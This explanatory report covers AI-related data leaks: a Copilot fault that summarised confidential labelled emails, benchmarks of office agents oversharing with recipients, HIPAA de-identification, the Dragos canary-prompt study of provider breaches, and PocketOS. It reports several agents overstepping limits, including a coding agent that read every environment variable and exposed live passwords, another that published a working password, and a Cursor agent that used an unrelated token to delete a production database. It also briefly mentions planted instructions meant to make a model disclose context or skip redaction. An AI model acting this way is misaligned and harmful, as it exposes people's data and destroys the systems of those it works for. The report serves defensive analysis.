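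Alerts seen by The Stack show that Microsoft found the cause and began to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the problem on February 3. The rollout took much longer, with the fix reaching most affected systems by February 20, according to TechInformed, which adds that the public notices did not include the number of affected customers or emails. Few people noticed the advisory until the news site BleepingComputer reported it two weeks after it came out. In its first alert, Microsoft had described the problem only as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages".

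CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* says the alert also reached Britain's National Health Service, which reportedly logged the issue internally after somebody reposted the alert on its support portal. This suggests that the health service knew of the fault, but doesn't show that Copilot summarised any message about a patient.

### Who could see what

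Microsoft told ITPro, for its article *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, and other outlets that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. The user had written the emails in question.

Suppose a personnel manager emails the company's lawyer about a planned dismissal and labels the email Confidential. She can open it herself in Sent Items. During the fault, she could also ask Copilot what work she had outstanding that week and get a summary that mentioned the dismissal. According to Microsoft, a colleague who asked the same question would have got nothing from her mailbox.

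The statement is plausible, but it addresses only part of customers' concern. The company's rule was meant to keep the email's text out of Copilot, no matter who was asking. If the manager asks Copilot to draft an update for her team, the draft could include a line about the dismissal, and she might not notice it. Microsoft also stores Copilot's answers in each user's interaction history, so a summary creates another copy of the confidential material. A planted instruction could also direct Copilot to disclose any text in its context.

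Microsoft did not answer when The Stack asked whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside organisations or left them. It later said that its data protection policies had "remained intact". Copilot did not apply customers' settings to two folders, though the settings themselves may well have been intact.

Tony Redmond, who runs the Office 365 for IT Pros book series, accepts that exposing drafts may matter less because the user has not yet shared them. Exposing Sent Items is harder to excuse, because confidential messages routinely end up there and it was therefore an obvious folder to test before release.

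### How Copilot decides what it may use

Two separate controls determine whether an email or file can contribute to an answer.

The first is the employee's own access. Microsoft explains that each prompt runs in the security context of the person who typed it, so Copilot can draw on an item only if that person has permission to open it. Two employees can therefore get different answers to the same question.

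The second control excludes items that the user may read but the company wants to keep away from the assistant. It combines sensitivity labels with data loss prevention (DLP). A sensitivity label is a tag on an email or file, such as Internal, Confidential or Highly Confidential. DLP is software that applies a company's rules about where information may go. An administrator can write a rule that prohibits Copilot from processing anything labeled Confidential.

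When Copilot's search finds such an item, the software should withhold the content from the model, but the item may still appear in the answer's list of sources. Redmond tested this with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" after the fix had reached his system. Copilot reported that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose its contents, so an employee can still learn that a message exists.

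Unlike an injection classifier, the rule checks only the label and does not have to interpret the text. But it works only if somebody has applied the right label and Microsoft's code checks that label on every path by which text can reach the model. The 2026 fault was in the code. The control was also fairly new. Microsoft (2025) had announced a preview of it for emails in June 2025 and planned the general release for that August.

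Even when the rule works, it covers only emails sent since January 1, 2025, and does not cover calendar invitations. For files, it originally applied only to those stored in Microsoft's SharePoint Online and OneDrive for Business. In *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), a notice first published on February 19, Microsoft promised to extend the rule to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever a company keeps them, starting in mid-April.

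Microsoft also offers a DLP rule that checks what an employee types into Copilot for patterns such as card or passport numbers. It can block the request or stop Copilot from using the web to answer it. The rule does not scan files uploaded with a prompt, and it would not have caught the email to the lawyer, because the manager's question about her week contained nothing sensitive.

### Old permissions become visible

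Inherited permissions protect a file only if the company has set them correctly, and many companies have not. For example, a payroll clerk might put a spreadsheet of salaries on an internal site and share it with the whole company. Nobody else knows it is there, so nobody opens it for years. Then the company buys Copilot, an employee asks what people in her department earn, and Copilot's search finds the spreadsheet. Copilot has not broken any access rule, because she already had permission to open the file.

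Microsoft calls such oversharing one of the most common risks in deploying Copilot. The usual causes it lists include sites open to everyone in the organisation, default settings that share with everyone, and files whose permissions no longer match those of the site that holds them. Microsoft also notes that some employees prefer to share files with large groups rather than individuals.

NHS England's guidance page *Microsoft 365 Copilot* notes that many health organisations in England share a single tenant, meaning one customer area in Microsoft's cloud. If a hospital marks a file there as public, staff at other organisations may be able to find it through Copilot. Mailboxes and folders in Microsoft 365 can contain consultants' letters and lists of people receiving care, although it does not hold the main clinical records. The guidance recommends limiting each account's access to what the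 person's job requires, auditing that access regularly, and reviewing or deleting records past their retention period.

Cleaning up years of permissions takes time. As a quicker measure, an administrator can switch on Restricted Content Discovery, which keeps a whole SharePoint site out of Copilot and company search. In July 2026, Microsoft removed an exception for files the user had recently viewed, edited or shared (Microsoft, 2026). The setting doesn't fix the faulty permissions, so people who were wrongly given access can still open files through a direct link, but employees who legitimately need the site can no longer find its contents by searching.

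### When the user may read it but the recipient may not

Permissions control who can open a file, but they do not determine what an agent should put in a message to someone else. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who asks an agent to use her email and documents to send an update about a job candidate. The agent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finds the candidate's background check and includes details from it in the message to the hiring manager. The recruiter is entitled to see the record, and the agent is doing the job she gave it. But the manager does not need the details, and the candidate would probably not expect him to have them.

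Privacy researchers analyse such cases with the theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that describe a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the sender shares the information. In the recruiter's case, these are the candidate, the recruiter, the manager, the results of a background check, and a request for a routine update. The same sentence would be appropriate if the recipient were the compliance officer who had ordered the check.

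On this view, no list of secret facts can be enough, because whether a fact is secret depends on who will receive it. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) distinguishes several ways agents get this wrong. An agent may pick up private material only because it is next to what the user wanted, such as the next entry in a calendar. It may respond to a vague request like "send the open tabs" by sending everything. Or it may send one recipient a selection of material that is suitable only for another.

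### How often agents disclose too much

Fu and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built 125 office tasks in which an agent must gather information and pass it on. The recipient may be the user's boss, a subordinate, a peer, someone in another part of the organisation or an outsider. By default, each task has four items the recipient needs and four the recipient should not get. A language model simulates the company's email, chat and calendar, and mixes the sensitive items with ordinary text, as in real documents.

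The same model then reads the agent's final message and marks which of the eight items it contains. If an agent conveys all four necessary items and one sensitive one, its leakage for that task is 1/4, or 25%, and the task counts as a violation. Some of the results were:

| Model | Tasks with a violation | Sensitive items leaked | Necessary items conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
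| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| o3 | 32.2% | 13.4% | 92.8% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, but it also left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. Across the nine models tested, those that conveyed more tended to leak more, though the correlation was moderate, at about 0.4. GPT-5 conveyed almost as much as Grok-3 with less than half the leakage, so an agent can be useful without leaking as much. Fu and colleagues found that larger models and longer reasoning did not solve the problem.

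The models were generally more careful with outsiders than with colleagues. GPT-5 committed a violation in 17% of tasks when the recipient was an outsider, 36% when it was a superior and 42% when it was a peer. A control that inspects only mail leaving the company would therefore miss most of the disclosures in this test.

These models are now old, and a language model both generated much of the material and judged the answers. Its judgements matched human reviewers' 83% to 91% of the time, which is good enough to show a large problem but not to distinguish models with similar scores.

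Guo and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026 on 936 tasks in working copies of 11 applications, including Gmail, Google Docs and WhatsApp. Each task comes with a list of protected details and enough other information to finish the job without them. To choose the protected details, they had a language model judge each candidate from the standpoint of three kinds of people, ranging from very strict about privacy to mostly unconcerned. They kept a detail only if all three objected to its disclosure, then checked it against the text of a privacy law or policy.

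They also made the tasks harder by having a model rewrite the instructions in ways that had led agents to leak before, for instance by asking for a briefing that the reader could understand without any other document. No instruction asked for protected information. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Because this was a stress test, these rates are probably far above those in ordinary office work. The same model's rate could differ by more than ten percentage points depending on the software it ran in, so a company cannot judge an agent by its model alone.

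Running each task five times raised the leak rates by only 4 to 19 points. If every run of every task had the same independent chance of a leak, Claude's rate over five runs would have been

1 − (1 − 0.325)⁵ ≈ 86%,

but it can have been no higher than about 52%. The leaks must therefore have been concentrated in certain tasks. This is useful to a company whose agent does the same few jobs every day, because a handful of trial runs should show which of them cause trouble.

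Agents also leaked some types of information far more often than others. On average, they leaked credit card details in 17.1% of cases and US social security numbers in 29.4%, but booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. A card number looks private in any context, while recognizing that a colleague's hotel booking is private requires thinking about who will read it.

### The coding agent that exposed passwords

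An agent can also expose data by looking for something in the wrong place. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 22, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, which holds a program's settings, during a routine code review. The assistant instead read all the variables stored on the computer and exposed working passwords. Developers often keep passwords in such variables so that programs can log in to other systems.

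TechRadar reports that the assistant admitted leaking passwords for live systems and access tokens for personnel software, after repeatedly reading entire configuration files over ten sessions. An agent's admission is generated text like the rest of its output, so the session log is better evidence of what it did. TechRadar also tagged the article with the name of a product from NordLayer, a security vendor that may have supplied this account of the leak and would benefit from the alarm.

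The mechanism is still believable. Reading every variable was a quick way to find one missing setting, and a person in a hurry might do the same, but printing passwords on her own screen wouldn't send them anywhere. When an agent reads them, they enter its context, which the software normally sends to the company that runs the model. Udinmwen's article attributes the repetition to a lack of institutional memory, since agents ignored past warnings. It is safer to keep live passwords off the agent's machine, and a code review rarely needs them.

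Coding agents have also published private material. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes a leak that affected more than 300 organisations. The agents posted the images, some of which showed billing records, on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code.

### Why injection filters do not help, and what does

The personnel manager's email to her lawyer and the candidate's background check contain no planted instructions, so even a perfect injection filter would pass both. Meta's AlignmentCheck, which compares an agent's actions with the user's request, probably wouldn't flag the update to the hiring manager either, because the recruiter asked the agent to send it.

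Filters that search outgoing text for personal data do somewhat better, because they can recognise a card number by its format, which would help with some leaks. But agents in Guo and colleagues' test already leaked card numbers least, and hotel bookings and personal preferences have no fixed format to search for.

Cleaning up permissions deals with the forgotten salary spreadsheet. It would have done nothing about the confidential emails, whose writers were always allowed to read them, and would not have kept the background check out of the update.

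To guard against the Copilot fault, a check independent of the code it guards should run at retrieval, just before text enters the context. Ndebugre (2026), in *BACGUARD*, tested a similar idea on ordinary web applications. A separate program intercepts each request, looks up the record's owner in the database, and blocks the request if the user has no right to the record. A false claim of ownership in the request has no effect, because the program uses the database to determine who owns the record. On six applications, the system blocked every attack in the test and wrongly stopped fewer than 1% of legitimate requests. An ownership check would not have stopped the Copilot leak, because the users had written the emails themselves. An equivalent for Copilot would look up each item's label and discard the text if the company's rule excludes items with that label.

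Customers cannot add such a check inside Microsoft's service, but they can test Microsoft's own. An administrator could put a harmless labelled message like Redmond's in every mail folder, including Sent Items and Drafts, and ask Copilot about it each week. A company doing this in January would have found the fault without waiting for the advisory.

If agents send messages, the company also needs to check the recipients. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* says the usual defence is to add privacy instructions to the agent's standing prompt, which leaves the decision to the model that overshares. Ordinary code can instead check whether each recipient is allowed to read the message's sources, as CaMeL and FIDES do. If the hiring manager has no access to the background check, the software blocks the update or asks the recruiter to confirm it.

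A check based on file permissions works less well when one document mixes what the recipient needs with what the recipient must not see. Fu and colleagues mention an agent that reveals the user's walk-away price in a negotiation. If the price is in the same internal notes as the delivery dates, the check will either block the dates or, once someone approves the message, let the price through too. Keeping the price in a separate file would let the software tell the two apart.

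## HIPAA: removing identities from health records before an AI service reads them

When a hospital asks an outside AI service to summarise a clinic note, it sends a patient's record to another company. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allows this in two main ways. The hospital can sign a contract that binds the AI company to protect the record, or it can first remove the details that identify the patient, after which HIPAA's privacy rule no longer covers the text. However, a contract does not stop an intruder in the AI company's systems from stealing the record, and software that removes names misses some of them.

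### When an AI company comes under HIPAA

HIPAA applies to health plans, most hospitals and doctors, and clearinghouses, which convert billing data between formats. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the law, calls all of these covered entities. HIPAA does not normally protect test results that a patient pastes into a consumer chatbot.

An AI company comes under HIPAA when it handles PHI on a hospital's behalf. HHS's *Business Associate Contracts* (2013) calls such a company a business associate, and the term includes subcontractors that create, receive, maintain or transmit PHI for another business associate. Suppose a clinic buys a note-writing assistant from a start-up, which sends each note to a company that hosts language models on servers rented from a cloud provider. The start-up, the model host and the cloud provider are all business associates.

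JD Supra's *HHS Publishes New Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* explains that HIPAA applies even to a cloud provider that holds only encrypted health records and has no key. A company that hosts a language model has even less reason to expect an exemption, because its software has to decrypt a record before the model can process it.

Each party in this chain needs a contract with the next. According to the law firm Hunton, the contract must, among other things, state the permitted uses of the data and require the company receiving it to safeguard it. When the contract ends, the company has to return or destroy the records if feasible. The AI company may use the notes only as the contract and HIPAA allow, so a line in its standard terms about "improving our services" does not entitle it to train a model on them. In its *Guidance on HIPAA & Cloud Computing*, HHS mentions a settlement with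 a covered entity that had put more than 3,000 people's records on a cloud server without such a contract.

HIPAA also has a minimum-necessary rule, which requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to send only the information a task needs. A service that suggests billing codes needs the diagnosis and the procedure, but not the patient's phone number. The rule has an exception for records sent to a health care provider for treatment, since a surgeon may need the whole history. An AI company is not usually a health care provider, so a hospital cannot safely assume that the exception covers a service that summarises notes. Staff access inside the hospital is a separate problem, and old permissions cause the same trouble there as with Copilot.

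### Two routes to de-identified data

HHS accepts two methods of de-identification, which it explains in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*. The first, called Safe Harbor, is a list of 18 kinds of identifier that the hospital has to remove:

| Group | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| The person | Names; full-face photographs; biometric identifiers such as fingerprints |
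| Place and time | Areas smaller than a state; dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89 |
| Contact details | Phone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses; web addresses; IP addresses |
| Numbers | Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and licence or certificate numbers; vehicle identifiers; device identifiers |
| Everything else | Any other unique number, characteristic or code |

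The list covers the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as the patient. A doctor's name can stay. The first three digits of a postal code can also stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. JD Supra notes that keeping even part of an identifier, such as a patient's initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number, would break the rule.

Besides removing all 18 identifiers, the hospital must have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify the patient, as the law firm Foley & Lardner points out. HHS gives the example of a record of a woman who gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once. Newspapers would have covered the birth, so someone could identify her from the record without her name.

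The second method is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical training examines the data, concludes that the risk of identification is very small, and documents the reasons. HHS sets no number for "very small", according to Hunton, and a finding may need review as technology and public information change. Hospitals use this method when Safe Harbor would remove data they need, such as the admission and discharge dates used to study how long patients stay.

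HHS also explains why exact dates and places are on the list. It cites an estimate that a full date of birth, sex and five-digit postal code can single out more than half of US residents. With only the year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the code, the share falls to about 0.04%. These figures are for tables with a few columns, whereas a clinic note contains much more about a person, including details in its sentences that no list of columns covers.

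European law treats coded records more strictly than HIPAA does. Under the EU's GDPR, a hospital that replaces names with codes and keeps the key has pseudonymised the data, which remains personal data for the hospital. It may not be personal data for an AI company that receives it without the key. In *EDPS v SRB*, a case about coded comments that an EU body had passed to the consultancy Deloitte, the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that this depends on whether the recipient has means it could reasonably use to identify the person. The court also held that the EU body's duty to tell people about the recipients of their data depended on whether the body itself could identify them, which it could. A European hospital therefore keeps its full duties for a coded note, while a hospital under HIPAA has no duties under the privacy rule once the note meets either of HIPAA's de-identification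 standards.

### How software redacts a clinic note

Suppose a clinic wants an AI service to draft a letter to a specialist from this invented note:

> 17 March 2026. Ruth Okafor, 91, record no. 40718823, tel. 555-0142. Lives in Pell Harbor with her son Daniel, who drives the town's only school bus. Erdheim-Chester disease since 2019. Started vemurafenib 13 March, fell 15 March. Mrs O. would like Dr Lindqvist to ring Daniel after the Harbor run.

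The redaction software runs on the clinic's own computers, and the AI service receives only what comes out.

The software first searches for patterns, such as three digits, a hyphen and four more digits. This finds the three full dates, the phone number and the record number. The software can also run a checksum on some kinds of number. The last digit of a payment card number, for example, is calculated from the others, so a random number of the right length passes only one time in ten. This keeps the software from deleting most long numbers that merely resemble card numbers. Social Security numbers have no check digit, so the software has to rely on their format and the words nearby.

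Next, a small model trained to recognise names marks the people and places. It should mark Ruth Okafor, Daniel, Dr Lindqvist and Pell Harbor. It should not mark Erdheim-Chester, a very rare blood cancer named after two doctors, because a letter to a specialist would be useless without the diagnosis.

A larger language model then checks the whole note for indirect references and can identify "Mrs O." as Ruth Okafor. The clinic has to run this model itself or have a contract with whoever does, because the model receives the note with every name still in it. An attacker could also plant an instruction in a referral letter telling the model not to remove the names.

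The software then replaces each identifier with a placeholder. It uses the same placeholder for a person throughout, so the AI service can distinguish the mother from the son. The list matching placeholders to real names stays at the clinic. HIPAA prohibits deriving such codes from information about the patient, which rules out the common shortcut of scrambling the Social Security number with a fixed formula. There are only a billion possible numbers, so anyone who knows the formula can scramble them all and look for a match.

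Suppose the pipeline catches "Mrs O." but overlooks the last two words of the note. The AI service receives:

> [DATE_1]. [PERSON_1], 90 or older, record no. [ID_1], tel. [PHONE_1]. Lives in [PLACE_1] with her son [PERSON_2], who drives the town's only school bus. Erdheim-Chester disease since 2019. Started vemurafenib [DATE_2], fell [DATE_3]. [PERSON_1] would like [PERSON_3] to ring [PERSON_2] after the Harbor run.

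Removing exact dates from a record can hide the fact that a patient's fall came two days after the first dose, which the specialist would want to know. Many systems solve this by shifting all of a patient's dates by the same secret number of days, which preserves the gaps between them. But HIPAA's Safe Harbor method allows only the year to remain, so a clinic that shifts dates would normally need an expert's finding that the risk of identifying patients is very small.

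Before the clinic's software puts the real names back into the draft letter, it should check that every placeholder is on its list, because a model can invent a [PERSON_4] or confuse two people and attribute the fall to Daniel. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) describes two earlier systems of this kind. In one, a gatekeeper language model replaces the identifiers and keeps the mapping. The other, Portcullis, rebuilds the answer inside encrypted memory.

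### What the redacted note still reveals

Part of the town's name survived in "the Harbor run". That is an ordinary miss, and a better model might catch it.

The phrase "the town's only school bus" is harder for software to catch. It contains no name, date or number, yet anyone from Pell Harbor knows who drives the bus. Safe Harbor's last category, any unique characteristic, arguably covers the phrase, but software cannot easily distinguish a unique job from an ordinary one without data on how many school buses the town has.

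The software left the diagnosis in the record because the clinic wanted it kept. If one person in a million has the disease and the clinic's state has six million people, the state has about six patients. Perhaps three are women, and probably no more than one of those is over 89. Even if the software had removed every reference to the town, the disease, sex, age group and state could be enough to identify one person. Adding the town's name would leave almost no doubt, because a town of 2,000 would have an average of 0.002 cases.

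To identify her, a reader would still need to learn elsewhere that Ruth Okafor has the disease. A neighbour might know, or anyone who has seen a family fundraising page. An expert could reduce the risk by changing the diagnosis to "a rare blood cancer", which would be specific enough for a study of falls among older patients but not for this letter. For a case like hers, the clinic is better off treating the note as PHI and relying on a contract, with the redaction as an extra precaution.

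### How many identifiers software misses

In a redaction system, low recall means missed identifiers, which expose patients, and low precision means needless deletions, which damage the note.

Software with a recall of 99% can still leave identifiers in many notes, because each note can contain many of them. If a note has 20 identifiers and the software misses each with an independent chance of 1%, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A hospital that sends 5,000 such notes a day would expose at least one identifier in about 910 of them. To bring the share of notes with a missed identifier below 1%, the software would need a recall of about 99.95%.

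Misses tend to be correlated, since a name recogniser that fails on an unusual surname may fail every time the name appears. In 1,000 notes with 20 identifiers each, 99% recall means 200 misses. If each miss fell in a different note, 200 notes (20%) would be affected. If the software missed every identifier in some notes and none in the rest, only ten notes (1%) would be affected, but each would still contain all 20 of the patient's identifiers. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor for the share of notes with at least one miss as well as the recall. Consistent replacement helps with repeated names, because once the software finds "Okafor" in one place, it can search the rest of the note for it.

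Software with 99% recall finds, on average, 19.8 of the 20 identifiers in a note. If its precision is 90%, it makes 22 deletions, and about two of them remove something else, such as "Parkinson's" from "Parkinson's disease".

Published error rates can be much worse than these. Desai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGPT*, tested a pipeline for companies that combines patterns, name recognition and a map of the company's own confidential terms. Their test prompts were synthetic, and none of the datasets consisted of clinical notes. On the set meant to imitate leaks of personal data, the results were:

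| System | Recall | Precision | Unsafe prompts missed, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeGPT | 70.0% | 100% | 18 |
| SafeGPT without patterns | 15.0% | 100% | 51 |
| SafeGPT without name recognition | 70.0% | 100% | 18 |
| Patterns alone | 66.7% | 100% | 20 |

Nearly all the protection came from the patterns, the oldest part of the design and the one that needs the least computation. The full system outperformed patterns alone by two prompts, which could easily be chance. On a second set of mixed healthcare, finance and confidential business material, SafeGPT found 68.2% of the unsafe prompts but also flagged 78.6% of the safe ones, and its precision fell to 40.5%. Patterns alone found the same share of the unsafe prompts and raised fewer false alarms.

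Desai and colleagues also report headline figures of 92% precision and 87% recall, which do not match their detailed results. Both rates average about 80% across their three datasets, including one of toxic content on which SafeGPT scored perfectly.

A system may miss more or fewer names in a hospital's notes than these results suggest. Systems built for medical text were trained on many more drug names and abbreviations, but real notes also contain misspellings and local shorthand that synthetic prompts lack. The hospital has to measure recall itself by having staff mark every identifier in a sample of its notes and comparing the software's output with theirs. The sample should include departments with unusual vocabulary and patients whose names are uncommon locally, since an average can hide a high error rate for either.

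### Two million planted secrets

Any identifying details the software misses go to the AI company, and the hospital then depends on the company's promises, which customers seldom have a way to check. HD Moore, the chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, built a way to check them. In 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing fake secrets that would reveal when somebody used them. Moore (2026) published the results on November 19 in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

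Many of these services forward requests to other companies. A router such as OpenRouter sends a customer's prompt to one of many inference providers, the companies that run the models. Prompts are encrypted in transit, but each company on the route decrypts them, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*.

According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), the planted secrets included web links, passwords, references to private code and kels to Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. The AWS keys worked, but they opened only empty accounts that logged every attempt to use the keys. Each secret went into one prompt to one provider, so if anyone tried a key, the team could look up the prompt, model, router and privacy setting it was sent with.

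The team also mapped the routes that prompts took. Some requests linked to an image on Dragos's server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. Others contained small errors, which made each company on the route add its own wrapping to the error message it received from the next company. The team traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

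### Which links leaked

Attackers had broken into three hosting providers, the earliest in mid-July, and none knew until Moore's team told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request the team sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours. The stolen keys included some from requests that the provider had turned away without passing them to a model, so the attackers were probably copying traffic as it arrived. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

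Other leaks happened without a break-in. Sellers on a marketplace for resold access to models offered the lowest prices, switched on logging and read what came through. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that one person in France, on a home internet connection, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. One key had reached the marketplace through a router that forwarded some of its traffic there without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped forwarding traffic there.

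The third source was a Chinese AI lab, which Moore did not name. Its systems opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. Prompts sent to American companies hosting the lab's models set off the same activity. Twenty-four days after one prompt was sent, somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it had a stored copy.

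Many of these prompts used a setting called zero data retention, under which the provider is not supposed to routinely store a prompt after processing it. The Chinese lab's systems opened links from about two-thirds of the requests marked for zero retention or no data collection. In two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests had the zero-retention setting. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

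Automated software can open a link from a prompt without a person reading the prompt. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises such an explanation from MiniMax, a Chinese developer. MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, including zero-retention ones, stored them in security logs and visited some of them automatically. It switched this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. It said it had found no sign, in the requests it checked, that anything else had reached outsiders. Automated scanning would not explain the link in the workplace chat, where somebody was evidently reading.

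The method also misses leaks in which a thief copies a prompt but never uses the key or the link. Health records are easy to steal undetected this way because a buyer can use a diagnosis without logging in to anything. The three breaches are therefore a minimum. The experiment does not measure how likely a hospital's note is to leak, since many of the prompts went through routers and resellers that a hospital with proper contracts would avoid. Dragos sells security products and so may benefit from reporting leaks, but several of the companies involved have confirmed problems of their own.

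### What the companies did

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on November 22 that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each one provider's entry point for one model), some only as a precaution. The research showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the removed providers are the three that Dragos found breached.

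Together AI, a hosting company, disclosed its own leak a day earlier. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company had kept samples of customers' prompts from four days in June and July for software testing. One of its coding agents then put a working password for the samples into public code. An outsider used the password to download the prompts, which included five of the researchers' decoys.

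Two other hosts reported intrusions that month. Ofonagoro (2026) writes in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that the Fireworks intrusion exposed conversations from Notion, another company's note-taking product. NEAR AI admits in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder could have watched requests as one server processed them, including those in the company's confidential mode.

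### What a contract can and cannot promise

Zero retention is still worth having because an intruder cannot steal prompts that the provider has already deleted. Together AI, for example, could not have leaked samples it had not kept. But the setting only controls what the provider stores, so it does not stop an intruder from copying requests as they arrive.

A hospital's contract should therefore define retention broadly enough to include security logs and test samples, where MiniMax and Together AI kept customers' data. It should also name every company that will handle the notes. HIPAA already requires a contract between each company and the next, so a router that sends each request to the cheapest host is a poor choice for PHI unless every possible host has signed. OpenRouter's customers can restrict requests to zero-retention endpoints, and Dragos recommends that customers choose the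 providers themselves and check that the settings change where requests go, but these steps don't replace missing contracts.

A breach can also go unreported because the provider doesn't notice it. HIPAA gives a business associate up to 60 days to report a breach after discovering it, and a breach counts as discovered once the company would have known of it with reasonable diligence. The three providers in Moore's experiment noticed nothing to report. A contract can require the provider to monitor for intrusions and let outsiders audit its systems.

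It can also let the hospital run Moore's test. The hospital would add a few invented patients to its traffic, each with a web link that appears nowhere else, and investigate any visit to one of those links as an incident. A single visit would show that a link had gone somewhere it was not supposed to go, though a month without visits would not prove that nobody was reading the notes. OpenRouter is adapting the method for continuous use.

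Redaction protects against everyone on the route, including companies the hospital doesn't know about. A thief who copied Ruth Okafor's redacted note would have a case history and some clues to her identity, instead of a name, phone number and diagnosis to sell. The hospital can also avoid the route by running a model on its own machines. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, though Dragos thinks running a model in-house makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

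### Records memorised in training

If a provider trains a model on stored notes, deleting the notes afterwards may not remove their contents from the model. Language models can reproduce training data word for word, especially passages that appeared many times, so a patient's details could turn up in an answer to a stranger. Private material does get into training data. For *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open training data, and found 221,303 working passwords and keys. One of them gave access to personal data on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population. The scan covered data that models may have learned from, but did not measure how often they repeat it. A hospital's best protection is a contract that forbids training on its notes, because no filter on the model's output can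 recognise every patient.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on such leaks. It compares two collections of records that differ in only one patient, and requires that no answer be more than e^ε times as likely with one collection as with the other. A small ε means that an answer reveals little about whether any one patient's record was there. Yang and Zhu apply the idea to agents that answer questions from a company's database, and show that for an answer of L tokens

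ε ≤ 2ΔL / T.

Here Δ is the most that one record can change the model's score for any possible next token, and T is the temperature, a setting whose higher values make the choice of words more random. With Δ = 0.1 and T = 1, the limit for a 200-token answer is ε = 40. That limit allows one patient's record to make an answer about 10¹⁷ times as likely, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful. The real leak may be far smaller than the limit. Raising the temperature lowers the limit but also makes a clinical summary less reliable. For a five-token answer the limit is ε = 1, a factor of about 2.7, so the guarantee is much stronger for a billing code than for a letter.

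## PocketOS: an agent that deleted a company's database

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent erased the live database of PocketOS, a start-up whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental companies. Nobody had asked for the deletion, which took about nine seconds.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Railway soon replied in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway had a reputation to protect, but they agree on the main events.

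### What the agent did

Developers usually test changes in a staging environment, a copy of the system that customers don't use, and keep it separate from production, the live system. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a login that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage.

To do that, it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single request with the token and the volume's ID, and Railway's software carried it out at once. The volume held the production database, and deleting it also deleted the backups.

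On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored a backup that was three months old, then spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since recovered all of PocketOS's data. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

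Railway then changed its software so that a volume deleted through the API, the interface that programs use, stays recoverable for 48 hours, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on May 1. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make clearer what each token permits. Tom's Hardware reports that Crane and Railway were working together on further improvements.

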